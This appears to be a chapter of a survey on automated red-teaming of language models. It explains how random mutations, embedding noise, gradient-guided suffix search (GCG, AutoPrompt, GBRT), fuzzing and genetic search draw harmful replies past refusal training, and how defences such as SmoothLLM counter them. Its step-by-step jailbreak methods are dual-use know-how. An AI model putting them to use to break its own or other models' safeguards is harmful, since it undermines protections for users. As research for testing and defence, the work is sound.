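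Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proves the general rule that, for a fixed number of tries, repeating a mutant never does better on average than drawing a new one. But the model has to process each new prompt before it replies. When that takes a lot of computing compared with generating a reply, sampling a few replies per mutant finds more for the same total computing.

### Best-of-N and its forecasts

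The best-known test of random changes is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024). It took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and generated up to 10,000 random variants of each by scrambling letters, changing capitals and altering characters. The researchers stopped testing a request when a judge flagged a harmful reply, and then read the flagged replies themselves. The attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, had succeeded for only 0.6%.

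Repetition alone accounted for some of this success. In a comparison limited to 500 tries, sending the original request repeatedly drew some harmful replies, but random mutants succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. The successful mutants were often unreliable. When the team sent them again at temperature 1, they drew harmful replies between 15% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 46% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. The team also found no significant link between particular edits and particular requests. Random edits seem to work mainly by producing many different prompts, any of which might draw a harmful reply.

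Hughes and colleagues wanted to forecast the result of a long run from a short one. They fitted a power law to the attack success rate A after N tries:

−ln A = aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. With a = 3 and b = 0.3, for example, the rate would be 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. If every request had the same 5% chance on each try, the rate would be above 99% after 100 tries. The slower climb makes sense if requests differ in difficulty, because the easy ones succeed early and the remaining ones are harder. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were too low for models with high final rates.

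Biroli tested the power law over a wider range and found that it does not hold. The main runs used 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 mutants of each, on two Qwen2.5 models. Most mutants were made by adding random noise to the embeddings. Under a power law, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded would form a straight line against the number of tries on logarithmic axes. The measured curve instead steepened, from a slope of about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. A smaller run with character edits followed the same general pattern.

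Biroli's alternative gives every request its own failure rate and assumes that the logarithms of these rates roughly follow a bell curve. Fitted to runs with at most 100 mutants per request, it predicted the share of requests still unsuccessful after up to 10,000 mutants to within a factor of about 1.2. The power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. A short run can support a forecast, but the tester has to estimate how much the failure rates vary between requests as well as their average. The tested models all date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. Biroli lacked the computing power for frontier models, and their terms of service forbade the experiment.

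Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. On the smaller Qwen model, one judge flagged at least 90 replies for each of the 400 requests, so a tester who relied on it without an audit would have reported an attack success rate of 100%. A second judge flagged no replies for five of the requests, and for 39 requests the two judges never flagged the same reply. In a blind audit of 500 replies, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

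### Are current models consistent on easy questions?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the newest models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The models answered each question six times, and the paper measured how often a model was right every time. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture. A variant keeps the same kind of task but may have a different answer.

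Kelly and colleagues score consistency on one question by calculating the chance that four replies picked from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model with five correct replies out of six scores 83% on a single try but 5/15, or 33%, on four. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions, so it is the chance that 16 replies in a row are correct.

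The table shows four of the models. The last column shows what the family score would be if every try were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | If all 16 were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
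| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

Models are much more consistent than they would be if each try were independent, and nearly all of the difference comes from repeats of the same question. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right 93.8% of the time, compared with the 84% expected from independent tries. A model that gets a question right once will usually do so again, and it gets some questions wrong every time.

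Failing one variant of a question is only weak evidence that a model will fail the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four questions in a family were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. For the 12 best models, the gap between these two scores was 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made an error, it missed only one of the four questions. A tester with a limited budget will therefore usually learn more from a new variant than from another repeat.

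How far this applies to random perturbation is less certain. People wrote the variants and kept only those that made at least one of seven models fail, so the variants are harder than a random sample of rewordings. Some may also be harder than their seeds for everyone. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. The exam also relies heavily on images, and about 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors. On text-only families, the nine best models had family scores between 83% and 97%. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the seeds right.

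### Adding noise to embeddings

A tester with white-box access can skip the text and alter the embeddings directly:

e′ = e + z

Here e is a token's embedding, a list of d numbers, and z is a list of d random numbers. z is usually Gaussian noise, with each number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The squared length of z is the sum of d squares that average s² each, so the length of z is about s√d. With s = 0.01 and d = 4,096, the length is about 0.64 and barely changes between draws.

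Whether noise of length 0.64 is large depends on the model, because the typical size of an embedding differs about tenfold between model families. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and that the embeddings of any two tokens are perpendicular, an approximation used by *LLaCO* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by removing noise from embeddings. The distance between two tokens is then √2, or about 1.41. The noise is almost half as long as that, but because its direction is random, the part of it that points towards any one other token is typically only 0.01. To bring the embedding closer to that token than to its own, that part would have to exceed 0.71, which is half the distance between the tokens and about 71 times the part's typical size.

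*LLaCO* gives a general formula for tokens whose embeddings have equal length. The chance that noise makes a particular other token the closer one is

Q(√(d(1 − c)/2) / κ)

where c is the cosine similarity of the two tokens, κ is the length of the noise divided by the length of the embedding, and Q(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds x. When d is 4,096, c is 0.9 and the noise is as long as the embedding itself, x is about 14, so the chance is practically zero even for two very similar tokens. For perpendicular tokens, the noise would have to be about ten times as long as the embedding before the chance reached three in a million. At that point it starts to matter, because a vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens.

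This makes it hard to turn noise back into words. The workaround mentioned earlier, using the nearest real token, is called projection. With moderate noise, the nearest token is the one the tester started from, so projection returns the seed. *NEFTune* (2023), a training method that adds noise to embeddings, confirmed this by adding noise to each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary. At the scales it uses, the noise rarely turned a token into a meaningfully different one. Much stronger noise does change the tokens, but the changes don't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the result resembles random token replacement.

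Without projection, the altered embeddings match no text, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points and random noise has effectively no chance of landing exactly on another one. The gaps between points are also much larger than the changes some tests make. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared each token's embedding in a very small BERT model with its nearest neighbour and recorded the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair differed by 0.030. The perturbations it studied changed each coordinate by at most 0.002, so none could reach another token.

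Models can still fail at these unreachable points. Biroli found that the median success rate of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B rose from zero to 18% when s increased from 0.013 to 0.017. By 0.04, the model's replies were no longer fluent. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so these values of s correspond to noise of length 0.8, 1.1 and 2.6. The useful range is narrow and differs between models, so Biroli had to choose s separately for each, up to 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B.

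A failure of this kind shows that the model's refusal depends on its embeddings staying close to their usual values. That is a practical weakness when the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can feed it any embeddings. To show that a user could cause the same failure by typing, the tester has to find a text mutant that also fails. If the noise causes no failures, that is only weak evidence that the model will withstand changes to the text. In the example with embeddings of length 1, replacing one word moves the embedding more than twice as far as the noise does, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

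Several recent experiments use noise to measure stability rather than to look for failures. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a question and its finished answer, and measures how much the probability of each answer token varies. Most of the probabilities vary little, and the tokens whose probabilities vary most mark the uncertain steps in the reasoning. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) increases the noise level s from 0 to 0.25 and tracks how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text. A model trained to avoid unstable configurations deteriorated less than the standard version, and its advantage grew with the noise.

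Testers can also add noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from its embeddings. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) did this at one chosen sentence and found that models can recognize the interference. An odd reply may therefore be partly a response to the noise itself, which ordinary prompts don't contain.

### Random edits as a defence

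Random edits can also protect a model. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the nonsense suffixes produced by gradient-guided search are fragile. On two open models of the time, changing 10% of the characters in such a suffix could cut the attack success rate below 1%.

Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random, and runs them all. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies that agree with it. If each copy independently has probability α of drawing a safe reply, the chance that most of N copies do so, for odd N, is

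Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

summed over every t greater than N/2. With α = 0.8 and five copies, this is 94%.

Random edits cause failures in Best-of-N and prevent them in SmoothLLM because the starting prompts differ. Models almost always refuse a plain harmful request, so the few edits that change the outcome produce failures. A prompt with an optimized suffix almost always succeeds, and edits mostly break it. Best-of-N also needs only one failure among thousands of tries, while an attack defeats SmoothLLM only if it works on most of the edited copies.

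SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee rests on the simplifying assumption that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Real attacks need not have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence. Robey and colleagues found that the edits also modestly reduce performance on standard tasks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character edits can leave a model unable to understand normal questions, and that they protect only moderately against attacks written in ordinary sentences. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) keeps the voting but replaces the character edits with random noise added to the embeddings of each copy, and takes a majority vote on every token of the reply.

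## How do gradients guide the search for a failing prompt?

Unlike random perturbation, gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to calculate each change, and it recalculates them after every step. The calculation is simplest for embeddings, and the methods for text build on it.

### Moving an embedding towards a failure

The basic update is

e(t+1) = P(e(t) + α∇s(e(t)))

Here e(t) is the embedding after t steps, s is the risk score, ∇s is its gradient and α is the step size. The projection P moves the embedding back to the nearest point of an allowed region whenever a step leaves that region. If the region contains only the embeddings of real tokens, P selects the nearest real token, as described earlier.

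Suppose an embedding has two numbers and starts at (0, 0). If the gradient there is (3, −1) and α is 0.1, the step leads to (0.3, −0.1), about 0.32 from the start. If the tester allows a distance of only 0.2, P shortens the move to about (0.19, −0.06) and keeps its direction. The next step needs a new gradient, because the first one was accurate only near (0, 0). A tester who uses a loss instead of a risk score subtracts the gradient to lower the loss.

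The allowed region depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps the altered embeddings within a fixed distance of the original prompt's. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, set no limit because they wanted to see a model's worst possible behaviour. They left the request unchanged and added new embeddings after it, which they updated by

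e(t+1) = e(t) − α · sign(∇L)

This method repeats the single-step method for images from the first section many times. The team compared five ways of using the gradient and found this one the most stable.

In a test with a harmless target, Schwinn and colleagues checked whether a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books still retained knowledge of them. They had GPT-4 write 55 short-answer questions, each with an opening for the reply that did not reveal the answer. After checking these by hand, they ran a gradient search that made each opening more probable. The model then answered many more questions correctly than when asked directly, so at least some of the knowledge was still in its weights. However, sampling many replies to the unaltered question, with the temperature tuned, also recovered a surprising amount. Testers should therefore compare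 gradient search with repeated sampling before attributing a result to the gradient.

Later work has used embedding search mainly as a quick measurement. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes it as impractical for real attackers, who can usually send only text, but tests whether its results can predict how well a model withstands slower attacks. Such predictions would help a developer choose between versions of a model during training.

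*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tries to speed up the search further. Computing a gradient normally takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the input, and then a backward pass through the network. The method skips the backward pass by using a simple linear formula to predict the gradient's direction from numbers the forward pass has already produced. The tester still needs exact gradients to train the predictor, and the predictor's errors may compound over several steps.

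### Choosing a risk score

A search looks for prompts that raise the tester's score, even where the score is wrong. For the cooking assistant, the tester could use a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply explains bicycle repair. The classifier can recognize a failure in any wording, but the search may also find prompts whose replies it wrongly scores high.

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) presents GBRT, a method that feeds a six-token prompt to a language model and passes both the prompt and a four-token reply to a safety classifier. It then follows the gradient from the classifier back through the language model to the prompt. Of 200 prompts the search produced, 71% made the classifier rate the exchange as unsafe. A larger, independent classifier agreed for only 33%, and for 12% when it saw the replies without the prompts.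 Often the search had found an unsafe-looking prompt that drew a harmless reply.

In a second version, the classifier received "Hi" instead of the prompt, so the search could succeed only by changing the reply. The independent classifier rated 57% of the replies as unsafe on their own. The search can still exploit the classifier's errors in reading replies, so the final judge should be a different classifier or a person.

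The other common score is the likelihood of a fixed target reply. If the target has m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

summed over the m tokens. If a target has four tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the whole target has a probability of 0.0625 and the loss is about 2.77. This is cheap to compute because the target is already known. A single forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens, and the model doesn't have to write a reply.

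A search that uses a fixed target can miss real failures and flag false ones. If an assistant meant to discuss only cooking begins "Start by taking the wheel off", it has failed, but the loss for the target "First, remove the wheel" may still be high. If it replies "First, remove the wheel of brie from its box", it has matched the target but has not failed, because it is still discussing cooking.

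Very short targets are especially risky because the search may find text that replaces the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out this problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* for targets that contain only the first word of a reply. For example, a suffix that asks for a joke makes the reply "Sure" more likely, but the model would then tell a joke instead of doing what the seed asked.

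The loss doesn't always show whether the model has failed, so it helps to read actual replies during the search. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the success rate was 68.5% when they judged only the first reply that contained the target, and 100% when they counted a success at any point in the search. They judged replies by checking for refusal phrases, so some of these successes may have been nonsense.

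Some targets are also impossible to reach. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵ five-token suffixes, and at temperature 0 each suffix produces one reply. There are 32,000¹⁰ ten-token targets, so no five-token suffix can produce nearly all of them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) tested random targets by trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. On average, each token the attack could change controlled much less than one token of output. An ordinary sentence such as "First, remove the wheel" should be easier to reach, because the model already gives its words a reasonable probability in some contexts.

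### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to use a gradient on text without leaving the set of real characters or tokens. Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

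∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters. The same estimate works for tokens. In terms of embeddings it equals g · (e_b − e_a), which is the approximation from the first section with the whole distance between two tokens as the "small" change.

One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and measuring them all exactly would take 13,800 forward passes.

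Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a program that sorts news stories by topic. In a sentence about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the program's label from World to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. To combine several edits, they used a beam search, which kept the ten best combinations at each step. This made the program mislabel more than 90% of texts, even when they required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label. Random character changes were much less effective. The edits hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

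Swapping whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other restrictions, they could fool the classifier with one or two swaps in only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Gradients speed up the search through valid replacements but don't increase the number available.

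### Why the best estimate can be a bad swap

The estimate is least reliable when the replacement is far away. Suppose a token has an embedding of two numbers, x and y, and the loss is

L(e) = 5 − 2x + y + 0.8(x² + y²)

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, 1). The tester has four possible replacements.

| Replacement token | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss |
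|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| (1, 0) | −2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| (−1, 0) | +2 | 7 | 7.8 |

The token at (3, 1) has the best estimate and the worst true loss. The gradient at (0, 0) does not reflect the last term of the formula, 0.8(x² + y²), which grows with the square of the distance. That term adds 0.8 for (1, 0) and 8 for (3, 1).

A tester who relied only on the gradient would swap in (3, 1) and raise the loss from 5 to 8. Running the model on the two tokens with the best estimates shows that (3, 1) gives a loss of 8.0 and (1, 0) gives 3.8, so the tester can choose (1, 0), the best of the four tokens. This check takes two extra forward passes.

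*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of check to find out what a language model has already learned about a task, without training it further. To classify film reviews, it adds a few "trigger" tokens and a blank after each review, and uses the word the model puts in the blank to decide whether the review is positive. The method picks one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model with each of them, and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability. It shortlists on one batch of reviews and tests on another, which makes it less likely to choose a token that suits only a few examples.

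The best trigger for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model labelled 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". The trigger makes little sense to a reader, but the reviews in this task come with correct labels, so the improvement is easy to verify.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues extended AutoPrompt into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which became a standard method for testing chatbots. "Greedy" means that it takes the best option found at each step, and each "coordinate" is one token position. The search changes a suffix of 20 tokens and leaves the request alone. With the published settings, each step works as follows:

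1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimated effect. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 candidate suffixes. Each one changes a single random position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate to measure its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

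Over 500 steps, the search makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how models process gibberish, used 256 candidates per step over 1,000 steps, for the same number of evaluations.

Without the gradient, finding the best swap would take far more evaluations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 possible single swaps. Testing them all for one step would take two and a half times as many evaluations as the whole GCG search.

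Each step tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps, so it will usually miss the best one. The method also changes only one token at a time, so it can get stuck if an improvement requires two changes together. The published algorithm keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix has a lower loss. The loss can therefore rise for a step, which may sometimes help the search continue when it would otherwise get stuck. The tester should therefore save the best suffix from the whole run, since the last one may be worse.

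GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt chooses one position and uses all its evaluations there, while GCG spreads them over every position. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of evaluations, trying to make the model Vicuna-7B produce an exact piece of text. GCG succeeded for 88% of targets and AutoPrompt for 25%. A likely reason is that some positions have no good replacement at a given moment, so a step that tests only one of those positions is wasted.

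Lowering the loss on one model does not always make a prompt more effective against another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on several open models and tried them on models whose weights they did not have. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The later changes seem to have exploited details specific to the open models. Someone who uses a stand-in to find prompts for a black-box model therefore has to test them on the black-box model itself.

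GCG works on token numbers, but a user types text, which the model may split into different tokens. For example, a search may put the tokens "punc" and "ture" side by side. If the vocabulary also contains "puncture" as a single token, the typed word may become that token instead, and the loss GCG calculated no longer applies.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) avoids this by converting each candidate to text and back, and accepting it only if the tokens stay the same. The study used GCG to test whether a typed prompt could bring back an unwanted trait in models trained to suppress it. The search succeeded on versions of Gemma and OLMo but not on Qwen. A failed search could mean that the model is robust or that the search is weak, so the study also ran GCG on comparison models, where it clearly raised the trait in four of six settings. The search may have been too small to find a failure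 on Qwen, since it used 64 candidates per step, compared with 512 in the original method.

### Mixing tokens instead of swapping them

GCG needs so many evaluations because it can only test whole tokens. A relaxation avoids this by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. One position might be 60% "whisk", 30% "pan" and 10% "wheel", and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Because the weights can change by small amounts, the search can follow the gradient directly and update every position at once. At the end, the tester has to turn each mixture back into a single token.

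The weights in a mixture must be zero or more and add up to 1, which an ordinary gradient step doesn't ensure. For example, if the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss gradient is (2, −1, 0) and the step size is 0.5, subtracting half the gradient gives (−0.5, 0.8, 0.2), which has a negative weight and adds up to 0.5. Projected gradient descent moves this to the nearest valid mixture, (0, 0.8, 0.2).

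Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of subtracting from them:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × gradient) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. With the same figures and η at 0.5, the update multiplies the first weight by e⁻¹, the second by e^0.5 and the third by 1. Dividing by Z then gives weights of about (0.21, 0.56, 0.23). Every weight stays above zero, so a token that looks bad early in the search can recover.

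Biswas and colleagues prove that, for smooth models and small enough steps, this update converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Their experiments used a modified update that the proof does not cover. The proof is also about the mixture, so it does not guarantee anything about the tester's final text.

### Gradients through a written reply

Mixtures also solve a problem with using a classifier as the risk score. Unlike a fixed target, whose tokens are already known, a classifier scores a reply that the model has to write first. The model writes by choosing one token at a time, and this choice has no useful gradient because a tiny change to the prompt usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally replaces it with a completely different one.

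Wichers and colleagues handled this with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing a token at random. If token i has probability pᵢ, its weight in the mixture is

wᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Each G is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance that token i gets the largest weight exactly pᵢ. Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to a single token. Without the random numbers, probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) stay the same when τ is 1 and become about (0.94, 0.06, 0.001) when τ is 0.25.

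GBRT uses this formula for each token of the prompt and the reply. The classifier therefore receives a reply made of mixtures, and its gradient can pass back through every step. A low temperature makes the mixtures more like real text but tends to make the gradient less stable, so testers have to tune the temperature. When the search ends, GBRT builds the prompt from the most probable token at each position.

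### What rounding loses

Turning a mixture or a free embedding back into tokens is called rounding, and it usually raises the loss. In the earlier example, the lowest loss for a free embedding is about 3.44, at (1.25, −0.625). The nearest of the four tokens is (1, 0), where the loss is 3.8, so rounding raises the loss by 0.36 but still finds the best token.

Searching over mixtures can do worse. The best mixture of the four tokens is about 80% (0.5, −0.5) and 20% (3, 1), which lies at (1, −0.2) and has a loss of about 3.63. It includes (3, 1), the worst of the four tokens, because a small amount of it moves the average toward a lower loss. Rounding to the token with the largest weight gives (0.5, −0.5), whose loss is 3.9, so the search misses (1, 0).

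Rounding can also completely undo a small change, as it does with moderate random noise. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), rounding completely undid adversarial changes on every task.

Several methods try to reduce this gap. Biswas and colleagues add a term to the loss that favours mixtures dominated by one token. They also round the mixtures after every step, measure the loss of the rounded prompt and keep the best one found. Like GCG, their method uses the gradient to find possible changes but chooses between them by measuring the loss of real prompts.

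Researchers can measure how often such searches fail by using a task with a known answer. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a prompt from a model's output. They gave a model one to ten random tokens, recorded the probabilities it calculated for the next token, and searched for an input that produced the same probabilities. Their method, SODA, starts with equal weights on every token in the vocabulary and adjusts them using gradients. After every step, it rounds the weights to actual tokens and stops if those tokens reproduce the recorded probabilities.

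On a very small model, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, compared with 11.8% for GCG. The mixtures alone don't explain this gap. Without its other features, SODA recovered only 23.4%, about the same as an ordinary search over embeddings. Two of those features matter for any search of this kind. One shrinks the numbers behind the weights after every step, which keeps the search from settling on a token too early. Removing only this feature cut the score to 20%. The other periodically clears the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients and, less often, restarts the search from random weights.

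The amount of information in the target mattered even more. When the searches had only 25 tokens of output text to match, and no probabilities, SODA recovered 3.6% of inputs and GCG 1.7%. Many different inputs can lead to the same text, so a search may match the output without finding the original input. This doesn't matter to someone looking for any prompt that makes a model fail, but it makes it harder to tell why the model failed.

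SODA found almost all the inputs of up to five tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten, even though an answer existed in every case. If a tester runs a gradient search for a 20-token suffix and finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that no such suffix exists.

### Unreadable prompts and fluency penalties

These methods select each token for its effect on the loss, with nothing to favor readable text, and far more token combinations are gibberish than sentences. Purpura and colleagues note that perplexity filters commonly block the results. Developers can use such filters to protect a model, and the perplexity check that Moshood and colleagues applied to their mutants would probably reject most GCG suffixes too.

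Unreadable prompts may work through some of the same features as ordinary ones. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) measured which tokens influence a model most and found that natural and optimized prompts depend on punctuation and nouns to a similar degree.

To get more readable results, a tester can add a fluency penalty to the loss:

total = L + λF, where F = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

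F is high when a language model assigns the prompt's tokens low probability, and λ sets the weight of F in the total, L + λF, which the search minimizes. Suppose a gibberish suffix has L = 0.5 and F = 60, while a readable one has L = 1.2 and F = 25. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 1.1 and 1.45, so the search selects the gibberish. Raising λ to 0.03 changes the totals to 2.3 and 1.95, so the search selects the readable suffix instead.

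Wichers and colleagues found more failures with a similar penalty, even though it restricts the search. The share of prompts whose replies the independent classifier rated unsafe rose from 12% to 62%, and that classifier didn't see the prompts. The penalty may have kept the search away from strange prompts that caused errors only in the first classifier. In a small human evaluation, people also rated the prompts found with the penalty as more sensible.

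Skapars and colleagues found smaller and mixed effects. The penalty raised exact recovery from 95.7% to 98.1% for sentences like those in the model's training data, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% for random tokens. This makes sense because the penalty favors fluent text, which helps only when the text being recovered is fluent.

Fluency also doesn't ensure that a mutant keeps the meaning of its seed. A search that can change every word could turn the puncture question into "How do I fix a curdled custard?", which is fluent but has a different meaning. GBRT avoids this problem by starting without a seed, but it therefore can't show that a change of wording caused the failures it finds. GCG keeps the original words, but its suffix may still add an instruction that changes the meaning of the whole prompt. A tester therefore still needs to check the meaning, which is harder with gibberish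 because readers may disagree about whether it means anything.

### Diffusion language models

The methods above assume a model that writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills in many positions at a time, over several rounds. Neyroud and Corley (2026) tried to apply GCG to one such model, LLaDA, in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*.

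Computing the loss was the main obstacle. A left-to-right model computes the probability of a whole target in one forward pass. For LLaDA, the tester has to blank out random parts of the target, measure how well the model restores them, and average over many such samples. The recommended number is 128 samples, each of which takes a forward pass, so the 256,000 evaluations of a standard GCG search would take about 33 million forward passes.

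Neyroud and Corley had little computing power and ran much smaller searches. Suffixes rarely worked and often led to repetitive or meaningless replies. Changing words inside the request worked more often but sometimes altered its meaning.

The loss also did not reliably predict which mutants succeeded. Among ten versions of one request, it ranged from about 25 to 117, and the only version that succeeded had the third-highest value. The searches that edited the request sometimes found a successful mutant and then discarded it for one with a lower loss. The percentage of runs that succeeded at some point was 11 points higher than the percentage that ended with a success. Reducing the number of samples did not make the loss more erratic, so random sampling error is probably not the whole explanation.

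It is too early to conclude that diffusion models resist this kind of search. The main suffix test ran for 60 steps with 32 candidates per step, or 1,920 evaluations, less than 1% of the standard number. The experiment covered only one model and 50 requests. A loss better suited to how these models generate text might also rank the candidates more accurately.

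## How does a test system choose what to mutate next?

A tester without access to gradients can still use the model's replies to decide which prompt to alter next and how. LEST chose its prompts and operators at random instead, but many other systems use the replies. Some of these systems need only a yes or no from a judge, while others need a score that starts to rise before the model fails.

### Keeping the best mutant so far

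The simplest method is hill climbing. The system makes several mutants of the current prompt, scores the reply to each, and continues from the mutant with the highest score. If the puncture seed scores 0.05 on the bicycle-repair classifier described earlier and three mutants score 0.04, 0.12 and 0.07, the system keeps the second mutant and alters it next.

If the judge answers only yes or no, every mutant scores zero until one succeeds, so the search has no basis for choosing among the failed mutants. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), which adapted software fuzzing to chatbots, describes one solution. It mutates templates, which are pieces of text with a gap for a question, and tests each template with 100 different questions. The template's score is the fraction of questions that make the chatbot fail, so even a yes-or-no judge can produce scores between 0 and 1. Each score requires 100 queries.

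A climb can also end at a prompt that scores higher than all its mutants but is still far from a failure. Occasional random choices help the search continue. *AdversaBench*, for example, chooses at random among its five operators one time in five, so each operator other than the current leader has a 4% chance of being next. If the leader stays the same, there is an 82% chance (0.96⁵) that the system never tries a particular one of the others in five attempts. An operator that does badly on the first few seeds may therefore get little further testing.

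Chance also affects which mutant scores highest, because a model's replies vary. One good score may be luck, as the unreliable successes in Best-of-N showed, so it helps to run the leading mutants several times before building on them.

### Combining prompts

Genetic search keeps a population of prompts. In each round, the system picks high-scoring prompts as parents, makes new prompts from them and drops the lowest-scoring ones. It makes some of the new prompts by crossover, which combines two parents. For example, "I'm catering a bike race. How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" and "Quick one, chef. How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" could produce "Quick one, chef. I'm catering a bike race. How do I fix a bicycle puncture?"

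*GPTFUZZER* uses a language model to blend two prompts, because cutting them in half and joining the pieces often breaks the grammar. Its other four mutation operators use the same model to write new content in a similar style, add text at the beginning, shorten the template or rephrase it.

Crossover is useful when each parent has a feature that helps by itself. If a feature works only in its original context, the combination may score lower than either parent. Crossing mutants of two different seeds can also produce a request that matches neither seed, so the tester has no original to compare it with.

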